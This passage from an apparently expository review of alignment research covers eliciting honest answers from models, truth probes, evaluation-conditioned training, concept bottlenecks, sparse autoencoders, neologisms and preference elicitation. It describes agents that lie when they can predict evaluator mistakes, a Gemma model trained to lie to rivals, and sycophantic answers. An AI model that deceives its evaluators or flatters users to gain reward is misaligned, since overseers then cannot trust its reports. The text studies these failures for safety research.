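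But developers can only reward answers that an evaluator accepts, so any agent that maximises the reward and can predict the evaluator's mistakes will be dishonest. The code reviewer, for example, misses nine vulnerabilities out of ten. An agent that recognises a vulnerable block of code would be rewarded 10% of the time if it said so and 90% of the time if it called the block safe. If she missed only one vulnerability in five, at random, the honest answer would be rewarded 80% of the time, and the agent would get more reward by being honest.

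The main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. In training, the same behaviour is then best whether the agent aims to tell the truth or to agree with the evaluator. A training strategy that does not distinguish between agents that do equally well in training may produce either kind, so it cannot guarantee an honest agent.

This proof depends mainly on the condition of indifference. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and a method that examines activations may favour one of two agents even when they behave alike. The theorem also shows only that a dishonest agent is possible, not how likely one is.

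Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers share the same variables and that every question refers to exactly one of them, so $c$ in Christiano's notation changes nothing. The direct translator is then as simple as it could be, yet feedback still can't guarantee that the agent learns it. Different concepts make the problem worse, because a preference for simple solutions might favour honest answers when concepts are shared but may favour the human simulator when they aren't. It also becomes unclear what honesty requires, and Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model.

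### Looking for the truth in activations

A truth probe predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true, regardless of the model's output. Researchers usually evaluate these probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one has an AUROC of 0.

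An early method, which needed no labels, looked for a direction in a model's activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite, confident scores. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) tested it with prompts full of wrong answers. These lowered the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on the same model stayed above 82%. The prompts had little effect on most of the other models.

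Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a harder test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow a wrong rule when it named Bob. On addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers then trained probes on the easiest questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on the hardest questions with Bob in the prompt.

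The best type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.79 for the correct answers. A probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, so the best type closed about 75% of the gap between them. Probes did best in the middle layers, and in later layers they sometimes followed the model's output rather than the truth. A detector for unusual activations distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. The probe results are encouraging because the probes' training didn't rule out learning to predict the model's output instead of the truth. As Mallen and colleagues point out, Alice's examples fit both "the correct answer" and "what the model will say".

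Other probes have learned the wrong reading of their labels. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gave models a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. After reinforcement learning, a version of Gemma-2-9B lied to rivals every time. Jayabahu trained a probe on the ally trials, where the true bit and the answer the task requires are always the same, so the labels couldn't determine which of them the probe would track. On the rival trials, where the two are opposites, the probe's AUROC was 0.006 for the true bit and therefore 0.994 for the required answer. The probe had learned to track the required answer, so its low score for the true bit doesn't mean that the model had learned to hide the truth.

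When Jayabahu trained a probe on both kinds of trial, with the true bit as the label, it scored 1.000 on the same activations. The comparison with the first probe isn't quite fair, since the second had about twice as many examples. The second probe also needed labelled lies, which developers may not have for a model they have never caught lying.

In another test, two probes on a version of Llama both scored perfectly on ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. This is a small example of the ambiguity between the two reporters, except that the probe that scored 0.080 seems to track what the model is supposed to say, not what a person would believe.

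Probes can fail even when the model isn't deceiving anyone. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple factual sentences misclassified almost all negated sentences in layers 4 to 10, though they worked in the middle layers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on one kind of factual truth worked on others but missed sycophantic lies. Training on all the kinds together worked well, so the model did have a common direction that the narrower examples had failed to pick out. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that its truth probes may respond to something close to truth, such as how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than to whether the model believes it.

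### Telling the model about its judge

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use flawed feedback without a probe. Each training prompt includes a description of whoever is judging the answer. After training, the prompt describes an ideal judge instead. The hope is that the model learns how the judge affects what counts as a good answer, and can extrapolate to a better judge than any it was trained with.

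In their first experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on political articles with a progressive or conservative slant and labelled each article with its slant. When they asked for unbiased writing, the model treated opposing sides even-handedly in 64.8% of test pairs. Without labels the figure was 49.8%, and with shuffled labels it was 49.4%. But the model had scored 82.0% before fine-tuning, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop. The grader was an AI model from the same family as the one that wrote the articles, and Harris and colleagues treat the result as evidence of the effect's direction, not its exact size.

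In the second experiment, a Qwen model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Correcting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points. The label gave the judge's suggestibility. The researchers then tested the model with a label for a judge who isn't suggestible at all.

| | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
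|---|---|---|
| Wrongly agreed with the user | 47.9% | 21.6% |
| Accuracy | 51.5% | 73.8% |

The averages hide a split. Six of the nine runs with labels learned to respond strongly to them, and the other three stayed sycophantic.

This is a milder problem than the one in the vault. Correcting the user got a higher reward whenever the reward for agreeing with a wrong answer was below 1 point, so the model trained on plenty of cases where the truth was rewarded most, with labels that identified them. It only had to extend the pattern to a stricter judge. In the vault, no judge in training can detect the hardest kind of tampering, so a description of an ideal judge would have to refer to something the model has never seen rewarded. A model could also take "ideal judge" to mean a very careful person watching the video, in which case it would be a human simulator again.

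### Missing evidence or different concepts?

Nearly all of these experiments involve concepts that people and models share, such as sums, political slant and a secret bit. Researchers tend to choose such concepts because they need to know the right answer to score a method. The experiments therefore test whether a method can overcome wrong or incomplete feedback, as in the situation that Friedl and colleagues analyse. Partial observation could cause the same failures even if people and models shared every concept.

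Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, come closer to testing concepts. They tried the Alignment Research Center's first idea, training on easy questions and hoping for honest answers to hard ones, along with methods that use no labels. Their easy questions asked whether one number was larger than another. The harder tests contained a second, more prominent feature. Although the prompt specified factual accuracy, most methods sorted politicians' statements by political leaning. No method performed reliably. Political leaning and factual accuracy are both human concepts, so the methods failed by selecting the wrong human concept.

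The clearest case of a difference in concepts is a small test in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). The paper's method has a model label examples itself and searches for labels that are logically consistent and easy to predict from one another. On questions about truthfulness and mathematical correctness, models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on the correct labels. On judgements of which answer was more helpful and harmless, they did better than models trained on crowdworkers' labels. These results are good evidence that models acquire concepts close to some important human ones before anybody gives them feedback.

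Wen and colleagues then pretended to prefer any poem that mentions the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. They designed the task to be impossible without labels, and the method did no better than guessing. The model could surely tell which poem mentioned the sun, but its concept of a better poem didn't depend on that. Telling the model about the preference in one sentence would probably have been enough for it to solve the task.

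Direct translation could be more complicated than simulation when a human concept corresponds to no simple feature of the model, but none of these experiments tests that case. Researchers could test it in a simulated world by training a predictor on the movements of millions of particles, tampering with the simulated camera, and asking whether a particular object is still in the room. They would know the answer from the simulation, even if the people who labelled the training videos didn't.

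## Can people read a model's concepts in human terms?

With a truth probe, researchers start from a human concept and look for it in a model's activations. They can also start from the model, extracting features it has learned and then trying to name them. Both methods attach a human word to something inside the model. To check a model's values, we need to know whether the word and what it labels cover the same cases, including cases nobody has examined yet.

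### Looking for a human concept in the model

In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, which estimate how much a classifier relies on a concept that the experimenter has chosen. To find out whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, the experimenter trains a linear probe to tell photos of striped things from random photos. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the probe's boundary and points towards the striped side. If $h(x)$ is the list of activations for image $x$, and $g$ turns activations into a score for "zebra", then

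$$S(x)=\nabla g\big(h(x)\big)\cdot v$$

estimates how fast the zebra score would rise if the image registered as slightly more striped. The method reports the share of zebra photos for which $S$ is positive. The experimenter then repeats the process with vectors trained only on random photos, and trusts the result if the two differ reliably.

Kim and colleagues checked the method on networks trained on captioned photos. They varied how often the caption named the wrong object, so some networks could do well just by reading it. They then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them, and the method's scores closely matched these results. They also gave people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels a network responds to. These people identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

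The vector depends on which photos the experimenter collects. Suppose the developers of the rubbish robot want to know whether money affects its reward, so they compare photos of banknotes with photos of random household objects. The probe could separate these by detecting flat printed paper. The developers would label the vector "money" and might find that the reward depends on it, but receipts would register as money too. They would discover this only if they included receipts in the comparison photos.

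Some human concepts appear even in models that never learned from people. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its activations. In a different chess model of grandmaster strength, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*). They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations. Accuracy would also drop if the model used these concepts early on to calculate something else, and then stopped keeping them in a form that a probe can read. Even when a probe detects a concept, the model's choice of move may not depend on it.

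### Building a model around named concepts

A concept bottleneck model avoids that last problem by making the final decision depend only on named concepts. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues (2020) built one to identify birds. One network takes a photo and scores each of 112 attributes, such as "black wings", from 0 to 1. A second network predicts the species from those scores alone. Their most accurate version identified about 80% of photos correctly across 200 species, roughly two percentage points less than an ordinary network. But an expert who notices a wrong attribute can correct it, and the model will predict the species again. In their tests, such corrections made the model more accurate.

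But the scores can carry information beyond the attributes they are named for, a problem known as leakage. Crows and ravens both have black wings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first network gives ravens a score of 0.97 for "black wings" and crows a score of 0.91. Anyone checking that attribute would find both birds scored correctly. But if nothing else on the list separates the two species, the second network can learn to call a bird a raven whenever the score is above 0.94. If the first network then gives a crow in bright sunlight a score of 0.3, and an expert correctly changes it to 1, the model will call the crow a raven.

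Anita Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. They trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and then used the scores to predict whether other digits were odd or even. Neither concept applies to any of those other digits, so the scores should have been useless, but the predictions were better than guessing. In the same year, Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues traced which pixels affected the attribute scores in a bird model. The scores often didn't depend on the part of the bird the attribute described.

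Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the decimals that carry most of the extra information. But it makes the model less accurate if the list lacks something the second network needs, such as a way to tell crows from ravens. Marton Havasi and colleagues (2022) gave the model a separate channel for whatever the list leaves out, but the contents of that channel have no names.

Leakage matters for values because developers can build reward models on named concepts too. If a score for "honest" also carries information about how formal an answer is, a developer who raises the weight on honesty will also get more formal answers. An ordinary check of the label would miss this, since honest answers would still score higher than dishonest ones.

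### Naming the model's own features

Researchers who used sparse autoencoders to analyse people's votes didn't need a list of concepts, but the method rests on assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that using it commits researchers to the theory that features are rarely active and that the network represents them as directions. The result also depends on choices unrelated to the network.

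The concepts an autoencoder finds in a model depend partly on the size of its dictionary. In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the entries of a first one and found that many entries could be broken down further. An entry for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A larger dictionary also contained some information that a smaller one had missed. They concluded that no dictionary size gives the model's basic units.

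The features a dictionary finds also depend on chance and on its training data. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random numbers at the start of training. The dictionaries shared only about 30% of their features. Connor Kissane and colleagues (2024) studied the direction that makes a small chat model refuse requests. A dictionary trained on conversations represented this direction with a few sensible features, while one trained on general text did much worse.

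The network under study was the same in each of these comparisons, so the differences between dictionaries can't be differences in its concepts. If developers find no entry for money in their dictionary of the robot's network, the robot may still have a concept of money that the dictionary missed.

An entry can also have a suitable name and fail on cases that the name plainly covers. This is called feature absorption, and it follows from the way training penalises active entries. Suppose a network represents the word "short" as the sum of two directions, one for words that start with S and one for this particular word:

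$$h=d_S+d_{\text{short}}.$$

The obvious dictionary has a column for each direction and needs two active entries to rebuild $h$. Training can instead store the sum, $d_S+d_{\text{short}}$, as a single column, which rebuilds $h$ equally well with only one active entry. The entry for "starts with S" then stays at zero for "short" but still responds to other words that start with S. David Chanin and colleagues described this problem in 2024 and found it in real dictionaries, where "short" was one of the missed words.

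The inputs that activate an entry most can't reveal absorption, because they fit the entry's name. To find the missing cases, someone has to collect examples of the human concept and check which ones don't activate the entry. For instance, developers might use an entry labelled "deception" to monitor a model. It could activate on invented facts and false promises but not on flattery, if flattery had its own entry.

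Results on practical tasks have been mixed. In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoder features did when the requests differed from those in training, so they gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. Anton Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data, where they knew the true features. The autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 9% of the features. In real language models, dictionaries that the researchers partly fixed at random scored 0.87 on a test of how well people's descriptions fit the entries, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A good score on such a test therefore shows that an entry is easy to describe, but not that the model computes with it.

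Newer methods don't use a dictionary. In one, researchers train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2025) call such models activation oracles. Their oracles could report facts and harmful tendencies that fine-tuning had put into a model, even though the model's input text didn't mention them. On all four main tests, the best oracles matched or beat other methods that use activations.

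A developer can ask an oracle follow-up questions about borderline cases, such as whether the model treats a torn banknote as money, whereas a dictionary label is fixed. But an oracle learns from questions whose answers its trainers already know, so it could learn to give the answer a human would believe (a "human simulator") instead of reporting what the model represents (a "direct translator"). It also has to answer in words people already have.

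### Concepts that nobody can translate

People could learn some concepts that only a machine has, given enough effort or a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if nobody can in practice put it into human terms, however hard they try.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that neural networks have few or no alien concepts that matter to what the networks do. In its strong form, the conjecture is that people could understand everything important about a model's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as memory aids. The weak form covers only most of the important behaviour. They argue that research on the inner workings of models can't succeed unless at least the weak form is true, but they don't argue that it is.

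The weak form might also be too weak for checking values. A person could understand 99% of the rubbish robot's decisions and still know nothing about what it does with money.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives reasons to doubt the conjecture. Like Dupré, it argues that there may be many ways to divide up the world, and it adds that some may be better than the human way for making predictions. But it doesn't predict alien concepts everywhere. A system that has learned to pick out dogs reliably may have no better way to predict what people call a dog than to use the features people use. According to the essay, alien concepts are much more likely in physics and mathematics, where people themselves keep replacing their concepts with more useful ones. They are also likely among concepts invented for a special purpose, such as the pawn, which nobody would think of without already having chess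 in mind.

People seem to state many of their values using both kinds of concept. A wallet is an ordinary object like a dog, while "stolen" is more like a pawn, since it makes sense only within rules about who owns what. A language model can learn these rules from its training text, which refers to them constantly. There is more reason to worry about concepts a model forms in areas where people have written little.

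*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* predicts that the gap between human and machine concepts will grow as machines become superhuman, since by definition people don't know how to do what such machines can. This doesn't quite follow, because a chess program could beat every human player by using familiar concepts and calculating much further ahead. Researchers would have to extract the program's concepts to find out whether it has any that people lack.

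### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to do this and then to teach the results to people. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and a worse one it had rejected, and recorded the network's activations along each. They then looked for the sparsest vector $v$ such that, at every step $t$,

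$$v^\top z_t^{+}>v^\top z_t^{-},$$

where $z_t^+$ are the activations along the preferred continuation and $z_t^-$ those along the rejected one. Such a vector represents something that the better plan has more of. Reversing the inequality gives something the better plan avoids.

Most vectors found in this way are useless, already familiar to people, or specific to one position. Schut and colleagues therefore kept a vector only if it could be used to teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They chose a version that rarely found the right move in positions exemplifying the vector, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This test removed 97.6% of the vectors. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could reconstruct them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games. Fewer than 2% of the original vectors remained.

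The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They solved one set of puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions to that set, and then solved a new set based on the same concepts. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

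| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but this looks too small. If the change on each concept is a whole number of puzzles, their totals imply a standard error of at least 0.32 across the 13 concepts. The average gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still fairly good evidence of an improvement.

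The experiment on the grandmasters is weaker evidence that they learned these particular concepts, because it had no comparison group. The experiment on the weaker networks had one, which trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games and improved less. The grandmasters might have learned only that AlphaZero's answers tend to be surprising, and started to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they argue that players this strong look for such moves anyway. They call the study a proof of concept because it was small.

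One of the puzzles shows how little a verbal label may capture. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. Several moves later, White sacrifices the queen. The sacrifice leaves White better off if Black's pawn has moved, but loses the game if it hasn't. "Develop the bishop" describes both ways of playing equally well, so it misses this difference.

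Schut and colleagues describe the underlying concept as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to reach strategic and defensive goals. They warn that this description may not capture the concept fully, and the description would hardly help anyone predict the move to g5. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before learning from examples and two of four afterwards.

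This suggests that people can learn some machine concepts that they can't yet put into words. It is weak evidence about how many alien concepts AlphaZero has. The researchers selected vectors that they could teach to another network, and their students were among the best players in the world. They could also only find concepts that the network represents as directions.

A similar course of examples could help developers check a reward model. They would practise predicting which of two answers the model scores higher, see its actual scores, and try again on new pairs. If they learned to predict the model well, they could judge whether they agreed with it in cases that matter, even without a name for what it rewards. But the practice pairs would have to include those cases, and unlike in chess, the developers wouldn't know in advance that the higher-scoring answer was better.

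### Inventing new words

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* proposes that people and machines should share new words, or neologisms, for concepts that existing words don't fit. A new word saves people from repeating a paragraph of description every time the concept comes up. A familiar word can also lead people to assume too much about what the machine's concept covers. When researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether text was positive or negative, they called it the sentiment neuron. A made-up name would have reminded people that the neuron's boundary between positive and negative might differ from the human one.

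To train a neologism, researchers add a word to a model's vocabulary and collect prompts that use it, such as a request for a recipe followed by "Give me a {new word} answer." Each prompt comes with an answer $y_c$ that shows the concept and an answer $y_r$ that doesn't. Training then adjusts only the new word's embedding $E_w$:

$$\min_{E_w}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal L(x,y_c,y_r)\big].$$

The loss $\mathcal L$ falls as the model becomes more likely to give $y_c$ and less likely to give $y_r$. Everything else in the model stays frozen, so the model behaves exactly as before on prompts without the word.

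A neologism can teach a human concept to a model. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, a Gemma model nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses would find a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. A new word for "diverse" made its guesses much more varied. Neologisms can also teach people a model's concepts. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a new word for "good" on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they used the word to ask for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good", the model refused, saying the recipe might be unsafe. Refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest. Someone who took "good" to mean "accurate" or "well written" would not have expected the refusal.

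Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the idea more fully on Gemma-3-4B in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They trained words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, short answers and deliberately wrong answers. On average, a word moved the model 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training examples.

They also asked the model what the new words meant, had a stronger model turn its replies into a description, and replaced the word in the prompt with that description. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, which is impressive because the training had included no definitions. But a description can pass this test and still be wrong. One word was trained on incorrect answers to questions, but its description included replying with a randomly chosen word or a random string of characters, which is a much broader idea.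 The description still closed 127% of the gap, presumably because a random string is about as wrong as an answer can be. The test measures whether a description produces the behaviour on the chosen scale, and two concepts with different boundaries can both produce that behaviour.

Some of the model's own synonyms made no sense to people. When the researchers asked it about the word for single-sentence answers, one synonym it gave was "lack". Asking the model for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of answers from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. These words are a problem for anyone who reads a model's explanation of its values, because an ordinary English word in the explanation may affect the model in a way no English speaker would guess.

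A new word may add little when people can already name the concept. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) compared new words with plain instructions in a Mistral model. The two worked about equally well for short answers, closing 95.5% and 94.8% of the gap. For answers suited to children, the instruction closed 85.7% and the new word 69.2%. When a prompt contained both new words, the result for child-friendliness fell to 23.4%.

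That last result is worrying because people rarely want a model to act on only one value at a time. Park and colleagues had trained their two words separately. When Hewitt and colleagues trained three words together, including on examples that combined them, the words worked better in combination than a handful of examples in the prompt did, though far from perfectly. The advantage was clearest for the word that meant answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability, a concept with no everyday name. The model produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% with examples in the prompt.

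A new word also seems better at picking out a concept the model already has than at supplying one it lacks. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trained one embedding to stand for the Eiffel Tower and another for an invented tower in Montevideo. With the first, the model correctly answered questions about the architect and the location. With the second, it treated the subject as a landmark tower but made up names, dates and heights, and its predictions for the location were split between Montevideo and Buenos Aires. If the rubbish robot's network already distinguishes banknotes from receipts, a new word might be enough to tie its reward to that distinction. Otherwise, the robot would probably need to learn new features from examples.

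## Can preferences be elicited in concepts both sides share?

A new word can direct a model to a concept it already has, but somebody first has to notice that the concept matters. A person's choices often don't reveal which concept matters, because the options differ in many ways. Some researchers therefore ask people about concepts as well as choices. They turn a model's guesses about a person into sentences she can correct, build rewards out of named concepts, or use the model to generate questions for her.

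### Turning choices into sentences

Suppose someone would rather watch *The Color Purple* than *Meet the Spartans*. One film is a drama and the other a spoof, but they also differ in cast, setting and year. If a model represents each film by 4,096 numbers, the standard formula treats a difference in any one of those numbers as an equally plausible reason for the choice. Even after 20 choices, countless ways of weighting the numbers would explain every choice.

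In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) observe that language models give sensible reasons for a choice when asked in text, even though training can make them generalise strangely, as it did with insecure code. Their method uses these reasons to narrow down the possible explanations for the choice.

They begin with 100 pairs of options from one domain, such as films. In some pairs the two options are close together in the model's representation, and in others they are far apart. For each pair, a language model writes five reasons to choose one option and five to choose the other. The language model then groups these 1,000 reasons into about 50 themes and condenses the themes into 10 or 15 dimensions. Each dimension has a name and a description of its two ends. For example, "Emotional depth" runs from "emotionally neutral" to "highly emotional".

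The language model then compares films on one dimension at a time, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns its verdicts into a score $s_k(a)$ for each film $a$ on dimension $k$. To find these dimensions in the films' embeddings $\phi(a)$, the researchers use ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights:

$$v_k=\arg\min_v\sum_a\big(s_k(a)-v^\top\phi(a)\big)^2+\alpha_k\lVert v\rVert^2 .$$

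The direction $v_k$ now represents the dimension. With ten dimensions, the learner describes the difference between two films with ten numbers, $v_k^\top(\phi(a)-\phi(b))$, and has to fit only ten weights.

People can also correct what the model infers. After each choice, they see statements about the three dimensions on which the options differ most, such as "You aren't into action intensity". In one version they keep or remove each statement. In another they can change it to any of five levels, from "prefer to skip" to "love". The learner averages their answers into a provisional weight $\bar\theta_k$ for each dimension and looks for weights that explain the choices without straying far from it:

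$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\;-\sum_t\log P(\text{choice}_t\mid\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The constant $\lambda$ penalises large weights, and $\mu$ sets how much the corrections count.

### Do the sentences predict what people choose?

In two preregistered experiments, 450 people judged which of two actions in a moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable, and 449 people chose between films. Each person made 20 choices. The researchers predicted each choice from the same person's other choices and measured how many percentage points of accuracy each part of the method added.

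| Addition | Compared with | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions | Ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Keeping or removing statements | Named dimensions alone | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Choosing among five levels | Named dimensions alone | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Random directions are a weak baseline, since ten of them capture on average only $10/4096\approx0.24\%$ of the variance in the embeddings, while the named dimensions capture about 15%. Wojtowicz and colleagues also used a stronger baseline, the ten unnamed directions along which the options vary most. The named dimensions predicted choices better than this baseline on dilemmas but only equally well on films, where the names made the model easier to read but no more accurate.

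Keeping or removing statements didn't improve predictions on films. People still preferred the summary based on these corrections to one based only on their choices, by about one point on a six-point scale. This preference was more than twice as strong as on dilemmas, where the corrections did improve predictions. The accuracy figures in the table use settings tuned on other participants, while the summaries used settings fixed before the experiment. With the fixed settings, the corrections improved accuracy by 1.8 points on dilemmas and 0.1 on films, so the preferred film summaries were still hardly any better at predicting people's choices.

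A likely reason is that each statement came from the choice the person had just made, so the learner gained little new information when the person kept it. The summary that people preferred also reflected statements they had already approved. Someone who picks a sad film may agree that she loves emotional depth, then choose a comedy the next day. Agreeing with a description therefore doesn't show that the concept in it predicts what a person will choose. The owner of the rubbish robot would agree that she likes a tidy house, but that isn't how she decides what to throw away.

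People may also agree with a statement but give its terms a different meaning than the model uses. The direction for "moral integrity" comes from a language model's comparisons of actions. Participants answered five practice questions and were told whether they were right, which gave them some idea of how the model used the names. But they didn't score the actions themselves, so we don't know how closely their idea of moral integrity matched the model's.

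### A list of values with no place for truth

Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied the method to chatbot answers, without testing it on people. The 15 named dimensions captured only 6% of the variance in the differences between the answers' embeddings. By their figures, the best 15 directions would have captured about 43%. The named dimensions could still explain more than 6% of people's choices, because embeddings also record topics and wordings that nobody cares about. The dimensions for films were useful although they captured only 15% of the variance.

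A more worrying problem is that the list has no dimension for whether an answer is true, though it includes conciseness, emotional resonance and even sustainability. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimated what makes users choose one chatbot answer over another. The largest effect came from judged accuracy, although 16% of users gave it no weight. Among answers of equal accuracy, users differed most over links, emoji and tables, and the list has no dimension for links or emoji either.

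### Paying for the right concept labels

Developers can instead choose the concepts themselves and build the reward model around them. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, use ten, including correctness, honesty, safety and readability. The reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\,c_k(x,y),$$

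where $c_k$ is the answer's score on concept $k$ and $w_k$ is how much that concept matters for this prompt. Correctness can therefore count for more in a medical question than in a request for a poem. Like other concept bottlenecks, the model can leak information through its scores that their names don't mention.

Labelling every pair of answers on ten concepts is expensive, so the researchers choose which labels to buy. Suppose several versions of the model fit the existing data equally well, and version $j$ gives probability $p_j$ to the first answer being the more honest one. If $\bar p$ is the average of these probabilities and $H$ is entropy, measured in bits, then the expected information from the label is

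$$\text{gain}=H(\bar p)-\operatorname{average}_j H(p_j).$$

If two versions predict 90% and 10%, the gain is $1-0.47=0.53$ bits, because the label would help decide between them. If both predict 50%, the gain is zero, because they make the same prediction and the label wouldn't favour either.

Labels chosen this way made the concept scores accurate sooner than randomly chosen labels did, but the better scores did not noticeably improve predictions of the preferred answer.

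GPT-4o supplied all the concept labels in this experiment, so the reward model learned GPT-4o's concept of honesty. If that concept differs from people's, adding more GPT-4o labels would only make the reward model reproduce the difference more closely.

### Rewards built from a model's own features

A sparse autoencoder can supply features for a reward model without any concept labels. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, train one on activations from halfway through a Llama-3 model and make the reward a weighted sum of its features. The version based on the 8-billion-parameter model has 65,536 features, but at most 192 are active for any answer, so a developer can list every feature that contributed to a score. The weights are learned from ordinary comparisons between answers, and GPT-4o names the features afterwards from texts that activate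 them.

This did not make the reward model less accurate. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models prefer the right answers, and the best other model in the comparison scored 72.5. When the researchers replaced the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4.

They also changed the weight on one safety feature, which raised the scores of safe answers to safety questions and left the other scores largely unchanged. But the test pooled the unsafe answers to those questions with answers to every other kind of question, so it might not have shown a rise in the scores of unsafe answers.

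Some of the feature names fit poorly. One of the three texts published for "Ethical considerations" is only an offer to answer further questions. One of those for "Derogatory and offensive" is a mild joke about an American, a Brit and a German in a bar. A developer who raised the weight on "Ethical considerations" to get more ethical answers might also get more answers that end with a polite offer of help.

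*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses votes to select features as well as to weight them. It counts how often each feature is active in preferred and in rejected answers, and keeps the 128 features most typical of each group. A small network then learns to score answers from these 256 features. With about 1,000 labelled examples, SparseRM beat all the reward models it was compared with on a truthfulness test and most of them on two safety tests.

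This kind of selection can pick out any difference between the two groups, including ones people don't care about. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an autoencoder on activations from high-reward and low-reward reasoning. Most of what separated the two was whether the solution looked complete. Someone who labeled these features "good reasoning" would be describing what they had hoped to find instead of what the features mostly tracked.

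### Having the model ask

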